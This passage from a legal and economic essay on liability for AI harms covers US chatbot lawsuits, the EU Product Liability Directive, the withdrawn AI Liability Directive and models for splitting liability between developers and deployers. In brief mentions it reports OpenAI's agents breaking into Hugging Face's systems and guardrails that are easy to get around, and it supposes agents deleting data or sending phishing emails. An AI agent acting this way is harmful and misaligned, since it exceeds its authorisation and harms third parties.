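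The changes at OpenAI are harder to evaluate. Parental controls help only if parents know about them and teenagers agree to link their accounts. The attorneys general complain that some of OpenAI's guardrails are easy to get around.

The timing of these changes doesn't show that liability caused all of them, because the lawsuits coincided with other pressure. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified to the Senate the same month. In October, California passed a law requiring companion chatbots to have safeguards against suicide. Later that month, senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, and Character.AI announced its own ban the next day, citing news reports and questions from regulators.

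In a roughly comparable case, Meta said in August 2025 that it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers, after a Reuters investigation revealed internal rules that allowed "sensual" conversations with children. Bad publicity and angry politicians can apparently produce similar changes without a wrongful-death suit. Companies may also have been working on some features before they were sued, and the lawsuit may only have brought forward the announcement.

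Lawsuits can also influence companies through publicity, since they give journalists internal documents and a grieving family to interview. If publicity moved the companies, a rule with low damages but easy access to court might influence them as much as strict liability. The choice of rule matters more if they were mainly worried about paying damages. The dates don't show which explanation is right.

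Treating AI as a product could also affect how readily companies make safety improvements. California generally doesn't let a plaintiff use a later safety improvement to prove negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make one. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), its Supreme Court refused to extend this protection to strict product liability. It reasoned that a mass producer was unlikely to leave a product dangerous, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence from one plaintiff. If ChatGPT is a product, the Raines could therefore cite the parental controls as evidence that a safer design was possible. The court's reasoning seems right for a company with a billion users.

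A better study would compare companies that face the same publicity and regulation but different liability, and would count harmful conversations instead of announcements. The state courts now hearing similar claims against OpenAI may disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product, which would normally let researchers compare states. But if OpenAI offers the same chatbot in every state, the strictest court will influence its design everywhere, and the comparison would show no difference even if liability had a large effect.

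## Product liability in the European Union: software counts as a product, services do not

American courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product, but the European Union has settled the question in legislation. Directive 2024/2853, which replaces a 1985 product liability law, covers software however it is supplied, including online and by subscription. Its preamble treats AI developers as manufacturers, and a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it was careful. How much this strengthens a developer's incentives depends on which harms the Directive covers and what courts count as a defect.

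### Software, services and information

The Directive does not apply to services as such. A nurse who gives bad advice over the telephone is providing a service, so the patient's claim depends on national law. The main exception is a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions, if the manufacturer controls that service. If a company sells a watch that sends heart readings to an AI model in a data centre, the company is liable for a defect in the model as it would be for a faulty part inside the watch.

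Information, such as the contents of an e-book, is not a product either. The Court of Justice of the European Union drew a similar line under the old law in its *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). In December 2016 an Austrian newspaper recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and mistakenly told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours, had a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and the paper merely carried it. She could still bring a claim based on fault under national law.

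A developer could argue that its chatbot's medical advice is also just information. But the court found that the horseradish article was not one of the newspaper's inherent characteristics, whereas a model's tendency to give wrong answers comes from the model itself. The Directive's preamble also states that software can cause damage "through its execution". The patient's argument therefore seems stronger for a triage assistant, which exists to give advice, than for a general chatbot that finds the horseradish article online and repeats it accurately. If courts accepted the developer's argument, they would recreate the American distinction between an app and the ideas in it, with the same weak incentive to make the answers correct.

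### Which harms count

Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm. The table applies the EU rules to some accidents an AI system might cause.

| Accident | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A triage assistant tells a man with a heart attack to rest, and he is left disabled | Yes | Personal injury, including lost income |
| A companion chatbot worsens a user's depression | Yes, if a doctor certifies the damage | Medically recognised psychological harm |
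| A coding agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes, unless the family can restore them at no cost | Destruction of private data |
| A coding agent deletes files that a freelancer uses for work and at home | No | Any professional use excludes data |
| A faulty AI system sets fire to a laptop that the freelancer uses for work and at home | Yes | Only purely professional property is excluded |
| A coding agent deletes a start-up's database | No | The victim is a company and the data are professional |
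| An AI agent sends a customer's savings to a fraudster | No | Pure financial loss |

The last exclusion matters more as people give agents access to their money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will bear any losses. The Directive would not help them recover the money from the agent's developer. It also would not help the victims in Weil's example of an agent that sends phishing emails and steals people's identities, unless they also suffered a covered harm.

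The Directive's exclusion of businesses is easier to defend when the business is a customer, such as a start-up that can back up its own database. Hugging Face, by contrast, had not chosen to deal with OpenAI's agents when they broke into its systems. The Directive gives developers no reason to protect a company in that position, because companies cannot claim under it.

For the harms the Directive covers, a developer cannot exclude its liability to victims in its terms of service, and member states cannot cap the damages. However, national law decides whether victims receive anything for pain and suffering, so the same injury may cost a developer more in one country than in another.

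### How the meaning of "defect" sets the incentive

Miriam Buiten, a scholar of law and economics, argues that the word "strict" is a poor guide to a manufacturer's incentives, because the victim must first prove a defect. The rule works like strict liability if courts readily find defects, but like negligence or even no liability at all if defects are hard to establish.

In the worked case, suppose a company sells the triage assistant directly to patients who know nothing about the risk. A court has to decide how many emergencies the assistant may miss before it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The company pays for all the accidents the assistant causes if it misses more than that number, and for none otherwise.

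| Missed emergencies per 100,000 consultations that a court tolerates | Precautions the company takes | Company's cost per consultation | Groups of one million it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Moderate | $7 | Three |
| 3 | Heavy | $6 | Three, and a fourth would break even |
| 4 | Moderate | $3 | Five |
| 10 | None | $0 | Five |

A lawyer would describe all four rows as strict product liability. The first gives the efficient result. The second leads to precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. The third gives the same result as a perfect negligence rule, including too much activity, and the fourth gives the same result as no liability.

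Courts might instead ask whether the assistant does better than a nurse, who misses 6 emergencies per 100,000 in the earlier example. Under this standard, a company that could reach 6 by spending $2 would stop there, even though another dollar would cut the number to 4 and prevent $2 of harm. This standard becomes less useful as AI systems surpass human performance.

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, which differs from the American risk-utility test for design defects. Buiten criticises the draft for not clearly letting courts weigh a safer design against its cost. She also doubts that people have accurate expectations of AI, which makes different mistakes from humans. Some drivers, for example, have trusted Tesla's driver-assistance system too much. Courts have sometimes held that the public may expect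 more safety than a product statistically provides, so a developer can't rely on showing that its system has fewer accidents than people do.

Several provisions favour victims. Article 7 requires courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage has failed to do so. The preamble's example is a smoke alarm, and a triage assistant that misses a heart attack is arguably similar. Warning users that the assistant makes mistakes does not excuse a defect, since under the preamble a company cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. However, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so evidence that a rival assistant misses half as many emergencies carries less weight in Europe than in the United States.

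Buiten would base the liability standard on who controls a risk and who can see it. Manufacturers would be strictly liable for serious risks that users cannot easily recognise, while users would bear obvious risks and the results of unreasonable misuse. The company would be liable for missed heart attacks because patients cannot check the advice. A programmer who gives a coding agent unlimited access after clear warnings would have a much weaker claim. Autonomous systems are harder to classify because neither side fully controls them, but the developer still decides how much to test them.

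Buiten also wants courts to rely more on safety regulations and certification, which would replace vague public expectations with clearer rules that a developer can look up. The quality of those rules would depend on the regulator. For AI, the change will also take time, since the EU has delayed a core part of its AI Act, according to Stanciuc. Until then, a developer has to guess which standard in the table a court will apply. The earlier analysis of uncertain standards suggests that companies take too little care when they have almost no idea what a court requires.

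### Systems that change after release

Under the old law, a manufacturer could generally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This made sense for products such as ladders, which can rust after they are sold. The new rules remove this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a safety update, and that cause is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates, so a company that hosts its own chatbot has control throughout its life.

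Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. Buiten, analysing the draft, thought this factor could increase or reduce a developer's liability, because learning might also change what people expect. The final preamble supports more liability. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

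A developer may be liable for failing to issue a safety update, although the Directive does not itself require updates. Suppose a new virus spreads and the triage assistant, trained before it appeared, tells patients with its typical symptoms to stay at home. The developer could be liable for failing to update the assistant. It would not be liable merely for failing to offer an improved version that catches more heart attacks, because this liability concerns updates needed to maintain safety. If the developer supplies a fix and a hospital that runs its own copy doesn't install it, the developer is not liable for the missing update.

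These rules give a developer a reason to keep monitoring its model after release, which a one-off safety test or a fixed date for judging the product would not. But they also expose developers that retain control to more liability. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can no longer update the copies that other people run, and will probably avoid much of this later liability. The law thus slightly favours releases that the developer cannot repair. Free, open-source models developed and supplied outside commercial activity fall outside the Directive, although a company that builds one into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

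Developers also have a state-of-the-art defence, also called the development risk defence. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Courts consider the most advanced accessible knowledge, not what the company knew, so a developer cannot obtain the defence by avoiding tests that others know how to run. If the developer controls the model after release, later discoveries also count.

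AI developers in American courts seem not to have argued that their models' behaviour was impossible to predict, but in Europe this defence gives them a formal way to argue it. Its success may depend on how a court describes the defect. It may have been impossible to discover that a particular phrase would make the triage assistant ignore chest pain, but everybody knows that language models sometimes fail in strange ways. The defence will almost always fail if the defect is this general unreliability. It will often succeed if the defect is the specific flaw, and developers will then have less reason to invent better methods of finding such flaws. The preamble's statement about unexpected behaviour supports the first, stricter reading.

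### Proving a defect

The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Most patients could not do this for a large AI model without the developer's records. Under Article 9, a patient who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets, but the court can require the defendant to compile existing information into a new, understandable document. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes its product was defective.

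There are several presumptions of this kind, and the company can rebut all of them:

| What the court presumes | What triggers the presumption | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | The developer withholds its test results for heart attacks |
| Defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The assistant kept no record of its operation, although the law required one |
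| Defect | The damage came from an obvious malfunction | The assistant answered a question about chest pain with advice on sprained ankles |
| Causal link | The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The assistant missed a heart attack, and the patient's heart was damaged |
| Defect, causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult, and the patient shows that the point is likely to be true | Proof would mean explaining how the model works inside |

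The last presumption matters most for AI. The preamble lists machine learning as a source of complexity, and a patient does not have to explain how the system's features make proof difficult. Many national courts normally require a high degree of probability, but in these cases a patient only has to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely.

The presumption about safety rules also partly solves the problem of companies that avoid writing things down. If the law required the product to keep logs, their absence counts against the developer. The presumption does not help if staff never record their doubts about a model, because product safety rules are unlikely to require them to.

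Disclosure should also make negligence-like readings of "defect" less harmful. If courts compare the assistant with safer designs, the patient will at least be able to see which designs the developer considered.

### Which countries are ready

A directive has to become national law before a patient can use it against a private company. The deadline is 9 December 2026, and the new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a correction moved the second date from 9 December. An AI model released earlier stays under the old rules unless a later update substantially modifies it, which roughly means changing what the model does and increasing the risk in a way the developer had not foreseen.

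Hungary passed its law in December 2025, Lithuania and Croatia followed in the summer of 2026, and Germany in October, so at least four of the 27 member states have finished. In August, Reed Smith counted twelve countries with draft laws, including Germany, and found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Patients in countries that miss the deadline, as Austria probably will, have to rely on older national laws, under which the status of software is less clear.

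Member states are not supposed to be stricter or more lenient than the Directive, except in a few permitted choices, such as whether to keep the development risk defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine countries that are keeping it, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, while Finland's draft leaves it out, as Finnish law always has. If nobody could have discovered a flaw in the triage assistant, a Finnish patient could therefore win a case that a German patient would lose. A country may also remove the defence for a particular type of product if this is proportionate and serves the public interest, and medical AI would be a natural candidate.

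Finland and Sweden have drafted a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for the last presumption in the table, and Reed Smith thinks the courts may have to decide whether this is lawful. A developer that sells the same model everywhere will probably design it for the larger markets and accept the extra cost of stricter rules in small ones.

### The patient and the hospital

In October 2000, 13-year-old Thomas Dutrueux was burned during surgery at the university hospital in Besançon, France, because the temperature control on a heated mattress failed. The hospital had done nothing wrong, but French case law requires public hospitals to compensate patients when the equipment they use fails, so a court ordered it to pay him €9,000 and his health insurance fund about €6,000. The hospital appealed, arguing that under European law only the mattress's manufacturer should pay.

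The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in *Centre hospitalier universitaire de Besançon v Thomas Dutrueux* (2011). A hospital that uses a mattress made by someone else is not part of the chain that produces and sells it, so product liability law does not apply to the hospital. France could therefore make hospitals liable without fault, provided that the manufacturer could still be sued. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, then upheld the award in *N° 327449* (2012).

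The decision lets each country choose how strictly to treat hospitals that use AI. A French public hospital might have to compensate a patient whom its triage assistant wrongly told to rest, if a court counts this advice as a failure of medical equipment. The hospital would then have a reason that malpractice law does not give it to buy the assistant that misses the fewest emergencies. But the French rule comes from the special relationship between public hospitals and their patients, so it may not apply to the private chain in the worked case.

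Where there is no such rule, the patient has to show that the hospital was at fault, perhaps because it never tested the assistant or had nobody to check doubtful cases. If the hospital took moderate precautions, the claim will probably fail and the patient will have to sue the developer over a defect. The Directive's disclosure rules and presumptions apply only to the claim against the developer, so a patient who suspects that the hospital ignored warnings about the assistant has to rely on ordinary national procedure to find out.

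This assumes that the hospital bought a finished assistant. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it develops a product for its own use or puts its own name on a product. The chain in the worked case built its assistant on somebody else's model, so the patient could probably sue the chain under the Directive without proving fault. Hospitals therefore have a reason to buy finished systems and leave the supplier's name on them. That choice improves safety if specialist suppliers test their systems better than hospitals do, which seems likely for all but the largest chains.

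The line between products and services also affects whether hospitals adopt AI. Nurses provide a service, so a careful hospital pays nothing for the emergencies they miss. If courts attribute every emergency the assistant misses to a defect, the hospital pays for them, either directly or through the developer's price. It would therefore save $4 per consultation by keeping the nurses, although they miss more emergencies. Professional custom also penalizes innovators, but that penalty disappears once most hospitals use AI, while the one from product liability remains.

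In November 1990 the European Commission proposed a separate law on liability for services. Providers would still have been liable only for fault, but would have had to prove they were not at fault. The Commission later withdrew the proposal, but the Court of Justice cited it in the horseradish case to support its view that services need legislation of their own. The law would have helped patients who couldn't find out what had gone wrong. It would have narrowed the gap in liability between the nurses and the assistant only slightly, since a hospital that could prove it had been careful would still have paid nothing for its nurses' mistakes.

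### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission tried again in September 2022, this time only for AI. Its proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, which would have helped the patient suing the hospital. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage, and could have presumed a causal link unless the defendant rebutted it. The proposal would not have made anyone strictly liable, although in 2020 the Parliament had asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI.

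The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, and formally withdrew it that October. Sasdelli, in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, attributes the withdrawal to a lack of agreement and to calls for simpler digital rules. The Parliament's consumer protection committee had called the law premature and unnecessary in May. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* quotes a Liberal member who had heard from many stakeholders that there was "no known case" that existing law did not cover.

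That argument is weaker than it sounds. Some national law will apply to almost any accident, but a patient who cannot show how the hospital's carelessness affected the assistant's advice will still lose. Patients who expect to lose rarely sue, so one would expect few known cases whether or not the law works. Nobody seems to have counted the claims that lawyers turned away.

Axel Voss, a German centre-right MEP who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, argued that one set of rules would be simpler for companies than 27 national ones. Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI* reports that he and Benifei, an Italian Socialist, asked the Commission to bring the proposal back in an updated form.

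The Hugging Face breach revived the argument. Stanciuc reports that in a debate on 22 October 2026, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which people call "cheap, dangerous junk" and whose manufacturer has to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had also defended the AI Act as sufficient for autonomous agents at a summit that month.

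The main arguments on both sides are incomplete. The AI Act lets regulators investigate and fine companies, which may deter them, but fines do not compensate victims. The phone charger comparison is out of date, because from this month a developer whose chatbot injures a consumer faces the same liability as a charger's manufacturer. Van Sparrentak has a better argument for a new law that covers testing and development, because the product rules apply only once a company has placed a system on the market or put it into commercial use. Those rules also exclude corporate victims.

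Reviving the 2022 text would do little about that gap. OpenAI admitted that its agents had caused the breach, so proving causation was not Hugging Face's difficulty. A law aimed at such cases would have to cover harm to businesses and specify whether a developer that tested its agents carefully should still pay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. This would put the largest developers under a special rule but would not change the triage patient's claim against the hospital.

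## Dividing liability between developer and deployer

If a hospital deploys an AI triage assistant that wrongly tells a man having a heart attack to rest, he can sue the hospital over its service or professional care, or the developer over a defective product. But the hospital and the developer can use their contract to shift the loss between them after the patient is compensated. The law's choice of defendant therefore affects safety only if they can't or don't shift the loss back.

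### How a contract can undo the law's choice

Suppose thorough testing costs the developer an extra $1 per consultation and cuts the expected harm from $4 to $2. If the developer is liable for accidents, it spends the $1 to save $2. If the hospital is liable, it will pay up to $2 more for the tested model because the model saves it that much in liability, so the developer tests in order to charge the higher price, and patients are just as safe.

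The hospital's expected total cost is the same whether the law holds the hospital or the developer liable, because a liable developer adds the expected damages to its price and a liable hospital insists on a price lower by that amount. The two can also sign an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's legal costs and damages, which shifts the cost to the party the law did not hold liable.

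Two recent papers derive this result formally. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) shows that if customers can observe how accurate an AI system is, making the deployer liable gives both the developer and the deployer the right incentives. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes one developer that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which bear the cost of the model's accidents. If the law moves part of that cost to the developer, the developer raises its fees to match, and no company's profits or safety spending change.

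In both cases the deployer knows how safe the AI system is when it agrees a price. A hospital often doesn't.

### When the deployer cannot see the quality

If every developer says that it tests thoroughly and the hospital can't check, the hospital will pay the same price whether or not the developer does. The developer then saves $1 by skipping the tests, while the hospital, which is liable, bears $4 of expected harm instead of $2. The total cost of a consultation rises from $6 to $7.

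In De Chiara and colleagues' main analysis, a professional, such as a doctor or an engineer, decides whether to do something that benefits him but seriously harms other people in bad circumstances. An AI system recommends for or against it. If the system is reliable, the recommendation is correct. Otherwise the system hallucinates, and its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. The professional can pay to check the output, which exposes some hallucinations. The developer can spend money to improve reliability, but customers see only the general state of the technology, not what this developer spent.

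If the professional is liable, he checks and acts exactly as he should, because he gets the gains and bears the harm. But the developer invests nothing in reliability, since it can't charge for reliability that nobody can see. If the developer is liable, it does invest, but the professional can pass the damage on to it by following the AI's recommendation. If he has little reputation to lose, he follows every favourable recommendation without checking it.

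The paper illustrates this with a risky action that always yields 4 to the professional. In bad circumstances, which occur 30% of the time, it also causes 20 of harm to others and costs him 4 in reputation. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. These figures imply the following net benefits per decision, after subtracting all harm and investment costs:

| Chance that the system is reliable before the developer invests | What a liable professional does | Net benefit if the professional is liable | Net benefit if the developer is liable |
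|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Does not use it | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | Checks favourable recommendations | 1.12 | 0.99 |
| 80% | Checks favourable recommendations | 2.04 | 2.19 |
| 90% | Follows them without checking | 2.36 | 2.60 |

Deployer liability is the better rule when the system is reliable less than about 65% of the time, because the professional's checking prevents enough harm to justify losing the developer's investment in reliability. Above that point, developer liability is better because the professional has fewer errors to catch and making the developer liable raises reliability, for example from 80% to 89%. The deployer should therefore be liable only while liability makes it check, and the best rule may change as the technology matures.

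A legislature would find it hard to follow this advice, because reliability depends on the task as well as the date. The same model could need almost no checking for ordinary chest pain and a great deal for rare conditions. The result also depends on people being able to check. A nurse can read a triage conversation in a minute, but few customers could review thousands of steps by a coding agent. If a check is expensive or rarely finds the mistake, keeping the deployer liable achieves little.

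Better checking can weaken the developer's incentive to make its system reliable. A liable developer does not pay for the hallucinations that the professional catches, so if the professional catches 80% of them, the developer's reward for making the system more reliable falls by 80%. De Chiara and colleagues find that improving people's ability to supervise AI can therefore lead the developer to choose an inefficiently low level of accuracy.

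The trade-off disappears for activities that are worthwhile even without the AI's advice, because the professional behaves the same way whoever is liable and only developer liability makes the system better.

Hospitals are better informed than this analysis assumes, since a large chain can count missed emergencies and switch suppliers. The problem is worst for new models and for clinics too small to learn much from their own accident rates.

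### When the deployer trusts the system too much

A deployer may also overrate an AI system despite having a fair idea of its quality. *Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2022) studies a professional with this bias. In its example, an AI system predicts whether a patient has cancer, and the doctor can make an effort, which nobody else can observe, to work out whether this patient would benefit from intensive treatment.

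Full liability for the doctor works well if the doctor judges the system's accuracy correctly. The doctor thinks carefully and will pay more for a better system, which gives the developer a reason to improve it. Overconfidence weakens the developer's incentive. Suppose a liable hospital believes that its assistant misses only a quarter as many emergencies as it really does. If thorough testing cuts the expected harm from $4 to $2, the hospital thinks the harm has fallen from $1 to 50 cents. It will pay only 50 cents more for the tested assistant, so if the tests cost the developer $1, it skips them. The developer also profits from the hospital's mistake, because it can charge more than the assistant is worth.

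Full liability for the developer restores the reason to test, but then the doctor has no reason to think. Obidzinski and Oytana find that the best division can be a compromise that leaves the doctor just enough of the loss. The doctor makes the effort if

*k* ≤ (1 − *φ*)(1 − *v*)(*αh* − *vw*),

where *k* is the cost of the effort, *φ* is the probability that the doctor gives to the prediction being right, *v* is the chance that treatment pays off, *w* is what it is then worth to the doctor, *h* is the harm to the patient if the prediction is wrong, and *α* is the doctor's share of the liability.

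Suppose the effort costs $1,000, treatment has a 50% chance of being worth $40,000, and a wrong prediction does $100,000 of harm. A doctor who thinks the system is wrong 10% of the time makes the effort only if she bears at least 40% of the loss. If she thinks it is wrong 5% of the time, she must bear at least 60%. Overconfidence is therefore a reason to raise the developer's share of the loss, because its customers no longer reward quality, but also a reason to raise the doctor's share, because she is less inclined to think, and both shares cannot rise at once.

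A negligence rule avoids this conflict in theory. The developer pays for the whole loss if the system falls below a required quality standard, and the doctor pays for it otherwise. The developer therefore meets the standard, and the doctor, expecting to bear the loss, thinks carefully. In practice, it is hard to set the standard and to check whether a system met it. If the standard is too high, the developer may ignore it and pay for every accident, and a doctor who expects this stops thinking carefully.

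These results probably overstate how careless doctors would become, since doctors also worry about their patients and licences. De Chiara and colleagues model these concerns as a reputational loss, and find that a large one can make a professional too cautious under developer liability. He expects that he won't check the system's advice, so he avoids using it to protect his reputation. Someone with less at stake, such as a call-centre worker who passes on a chatbot's answer, is more likely to behave as the theory predicts.

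### Making the developer pay for what is left over

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose a different division. Deployers and victims pay for their own carelessness, and the manufacturer pays when neither was careless:

| | Victim careful | Victim careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Deployer careful** | Developer pays | Victim bears the loss |
| **Deployer careless** | Deployer pays | Depends on the state's rule for careless victims |

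The proposal goes further than product liability because the victim does not have to show a defect. It would cover harm caused by a robot in a situation its designers never foresaw. It applies only if a person has some control over the machine.

The total cost that Guerra and colleagues want to minimize is

(*wz*/*r*)*p*(*x*, *y*)*L* + *wx* + *zy* + *r*.

Here *w* and *z* are how much the deployer and the victim do, *x* and *y* are how much care they take each time, *L* is the loss, and *p* is the chance of an accident for a given amount of care. The developer's research, *r*, is added only once, at the end, because it is a one-off expense that makes every later use safer, whereas the hospital pays for a nurse's review each time. The ideal amount of research satisfies (*wz*/*r*²)*pL* = 1, which means that the last dollar spent on research prevents a dollar of expected harm.

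Deployers and victims take due care because doing so frees them from liability. The developer then bears all the remaining loss and can't avoid it by meeting a standard, so it does the right amount of research without a court having to judge that research.

The drawback is that careful deployers and victims pay nothing for the remaining risk, so they engage in too much of the risky activity. Guerra and colleagues answer that the developer can charge for each use. In the worked case, if a liable developer sold the hospital an unlimited licence for a flat fee, the hospital would provide five million consultations. The last two million would be worth $4 million to the hospital after its spending on precautions, but would cost the developer $8 million in damages. Both could gain by replacing the flat fee with a charge of $4 per consultation. The hospital would then stop at three million, the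 efficient number.

AI developers already charge many business customers by the amount of text processed. But a page of medical advice is riskier than a page of poetry, so a per-page charge to cover liability would have to vary with the use. A developer that can't tell the uses apart might ban medical ones, as DuPont and other suppliers did with implants.

This ability to charge for use is the main argument for placing the remaining risk on the developer. The developer can pass the cost of risk to the deployer because usage is easy to measure, while a liable deployer can't easily pass the cost of a bad system back because quality is hard to see. If the developer is liable, deployers don't need to know which system is safer, because the more dangerous one costs more. That would help both the hospital that can't see quality and the one that overrates it.

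The price works this way only if developers compete. *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?* (Langlais and Li, 2024) analyzes a monopoly that sells a robot with an autonomous mode, which the manufacturer maintains, and a manual mode, in which the user has to be careful. Any combination of strict liability and negligence leads both the manufacturer and the user to take the right care, but the monopoly may still do too much or too little research and sell too many or too few robots. No combination is reliably better than the others. Because only a handful of companies are at the frontier of AI, liability alone is unlikely to produce the right amount of research.

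Because developers escape liability by proving that the deployer was careless, the proposal also gives them a reason to collect evidence by building in logs and recorders, which victims rarely have the means to do. Guerra and colleagues count this incentive as an advantage, and it should make careless deployers easier to catch. But developers have no reason to make the logs equally good at recording the system's own failures.

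A deeper problem is that courts must be able to tell whether a deployer was careful. De Chiara and colleagues examine a similar rule, under which the professional pays unless he checked the AI's output. He checks too often because checking frees him from liability. If nobody can verify what the check revealed and he has little reputation to lose, he goes ahead even after discovering a hallucination. A hospital might likewise have a nurse click "reviewed" on every conversation. Residual liability for developers therefore works better for precautions that leave a trace, such as installing updates, than for paying attention.

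### One developer, many deployers

Another reason to doubt that prices will reward safety is that the same developer may supply hundreds of hospitals. In Tsoy's analysis, both the developer and its customers can reduce accidents by training the model further on safety data. A customer's own data suit its tasks better but help only that customer. The developer's training helps every customer, but the developer negotiates a fee with each one separately and receives only part of the gain.

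As long as the developer's customers also do some safety training and pay flat subscriptions, the developer invests *φ*^(1/(1−*ρ*)) times the level that would be best for the industry. Here *φ* is the developer's bargaining power, from 0 to 1, and *ρ* measures how well its training carries over to its customers' tasks. If both are one half, the developer invests a quarter of that level. The customers would collectively be better off paying it to invest more, but separate negotiations don't bring this about.

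Total safety doesn't fall in this case, because each firm makes up the difference with its own training, though the industry pays for the same work many times. A small clinic that buys access to a chatbot, however, is unlikely to train it, and if customers like this do nothing themselves, any shortfall in the developer's safety work means more accidents.

Shifting existing liability to the developer would not solve this problem, because it only raises the fees. In Tsoy's analysis, adding new liability makes accidents more expensive, which encourages safety work, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which discourages investment of every kind. The first effect outweighs the second if safety work can eliminate most of the new cost.

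Tsoy assumes that customers know how much the developer has invested, while De Chiara and colleagues assume that they don't. This largely explains why the same shift in liability has no effect in Tsoy's analysis but determines the developer's entire investment in the other. For a new and complicated model, the second assumption seems more realistic. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers harms that customers pay for. The fee mechanism doesn't cover harm to strangers such as Hugging Face, which no deployer was going to pay for.

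### What the contracts say

AI companies' standard terms tend to leave losses with the customer. Developers admit that their systems make mistakes and urge users to verify the output. De Chiara and colleagues think such disclaimers may reduce the developers' legal responsibility. Many developers also cap their liability. OpenAI's terms of use that took effect in December 2024 limited it to the greater of $100 and the customer's payments over the previous twelve months.

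Business software contracts also commonly cap liability at a year's fees, which can remove nearly all of a developer's incentive to reduce harm. Suppose the hospital pays the developer five cents per consultation, and a million consultations a year cause $4 million of expected harm. If the hospital had to compensate its patients and then proved that the developer was to blame, it would recover only the year's fees of $50,000, about 1% of its loss. Thorough testing that halved the harm to $2 million would save the developer nothing, because it would still owe $50,000.

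A liability cap can make sense for a large hospital chain that tests systems itself, since it may prefer to carry the risk in return for a lower price. A cap does more harm when the customer doesn't know how large the risk is or is too small to negotiate.

Such terms bind only the people who agree to them. The hospital's patient never signed the developer's contract, so a cap doesn't limit his claim against the developer. He has such a claim if the assistant was a defective product. If the case is about the hospital's service or professional care, the developer may owe nothing beyond the capped amount. Users of a free chatbot have usually accepted its terms, but the European directive stops developers from relying on them against injured consumers.

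Some developers have accepted liability instead. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers whom copyright owners sue over material that its AI tools generated. De Chiara and colleagues argue that such an indemnity encourages customers to adopt the tools and also commits Microsoft to avoiding infringement, since it will pay for any that occurs. An indemnity can therefore reassure customers who can't inspect the system in a way that a claim of thorough testing can't, provided that the company can afford to honour it.

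The pledge covers copyright claims but not claims over missed heart attacks. A developer that knows its training data can probably estimate its exposure to copyright claims, whereas a medical indemnity would also cover whatever the hospital did with the tool. Indemnities make customers careless for the same reason that developer liability does, so a developer would want conditions, such as a nurse's review of doubtful cases. Two companies with lawyers can write those conditions more easily than a court can after an accident. Clyde & Co's advice that hospitals should demand indemnities is therefore sensible, at least for hospitals large enough to get them.

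### When both are at fault

If a court finds both the developer and the deployer careless, it has to divide the loss. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can make any one defendant pay all the damages owed, and that defendant may then try to recover the others' shares.

Suppose a court blames the developer for 60% of a $100,000 injury, the hospital for 30% and the patient for 10%. Under proportionate liability, the patient can collect $60,000 from the developer and $30,000 from the hospital. Under joint and several liability, he can collect the whole $90,000 from the hospital, which can then pursue the developer for $60,000. If the developer pays, each party bears the same loss under both rules. The outcomes differ if the developer can't pay, or if its contract with the hospital caps what the hospital can recover.

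Joint and several liability thus gives the hospital a reason to avoid developers that are careless, poor or unwilling to share losses. It can also be harsh. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rich defendant who may have to pay $99,000 of a $100,000 loss when defendant and victim are each 1% at fault. As a compromise, American states commonly apply the rule only to defendants whose share of the fault reaches a threshold, often 50% or 51%.

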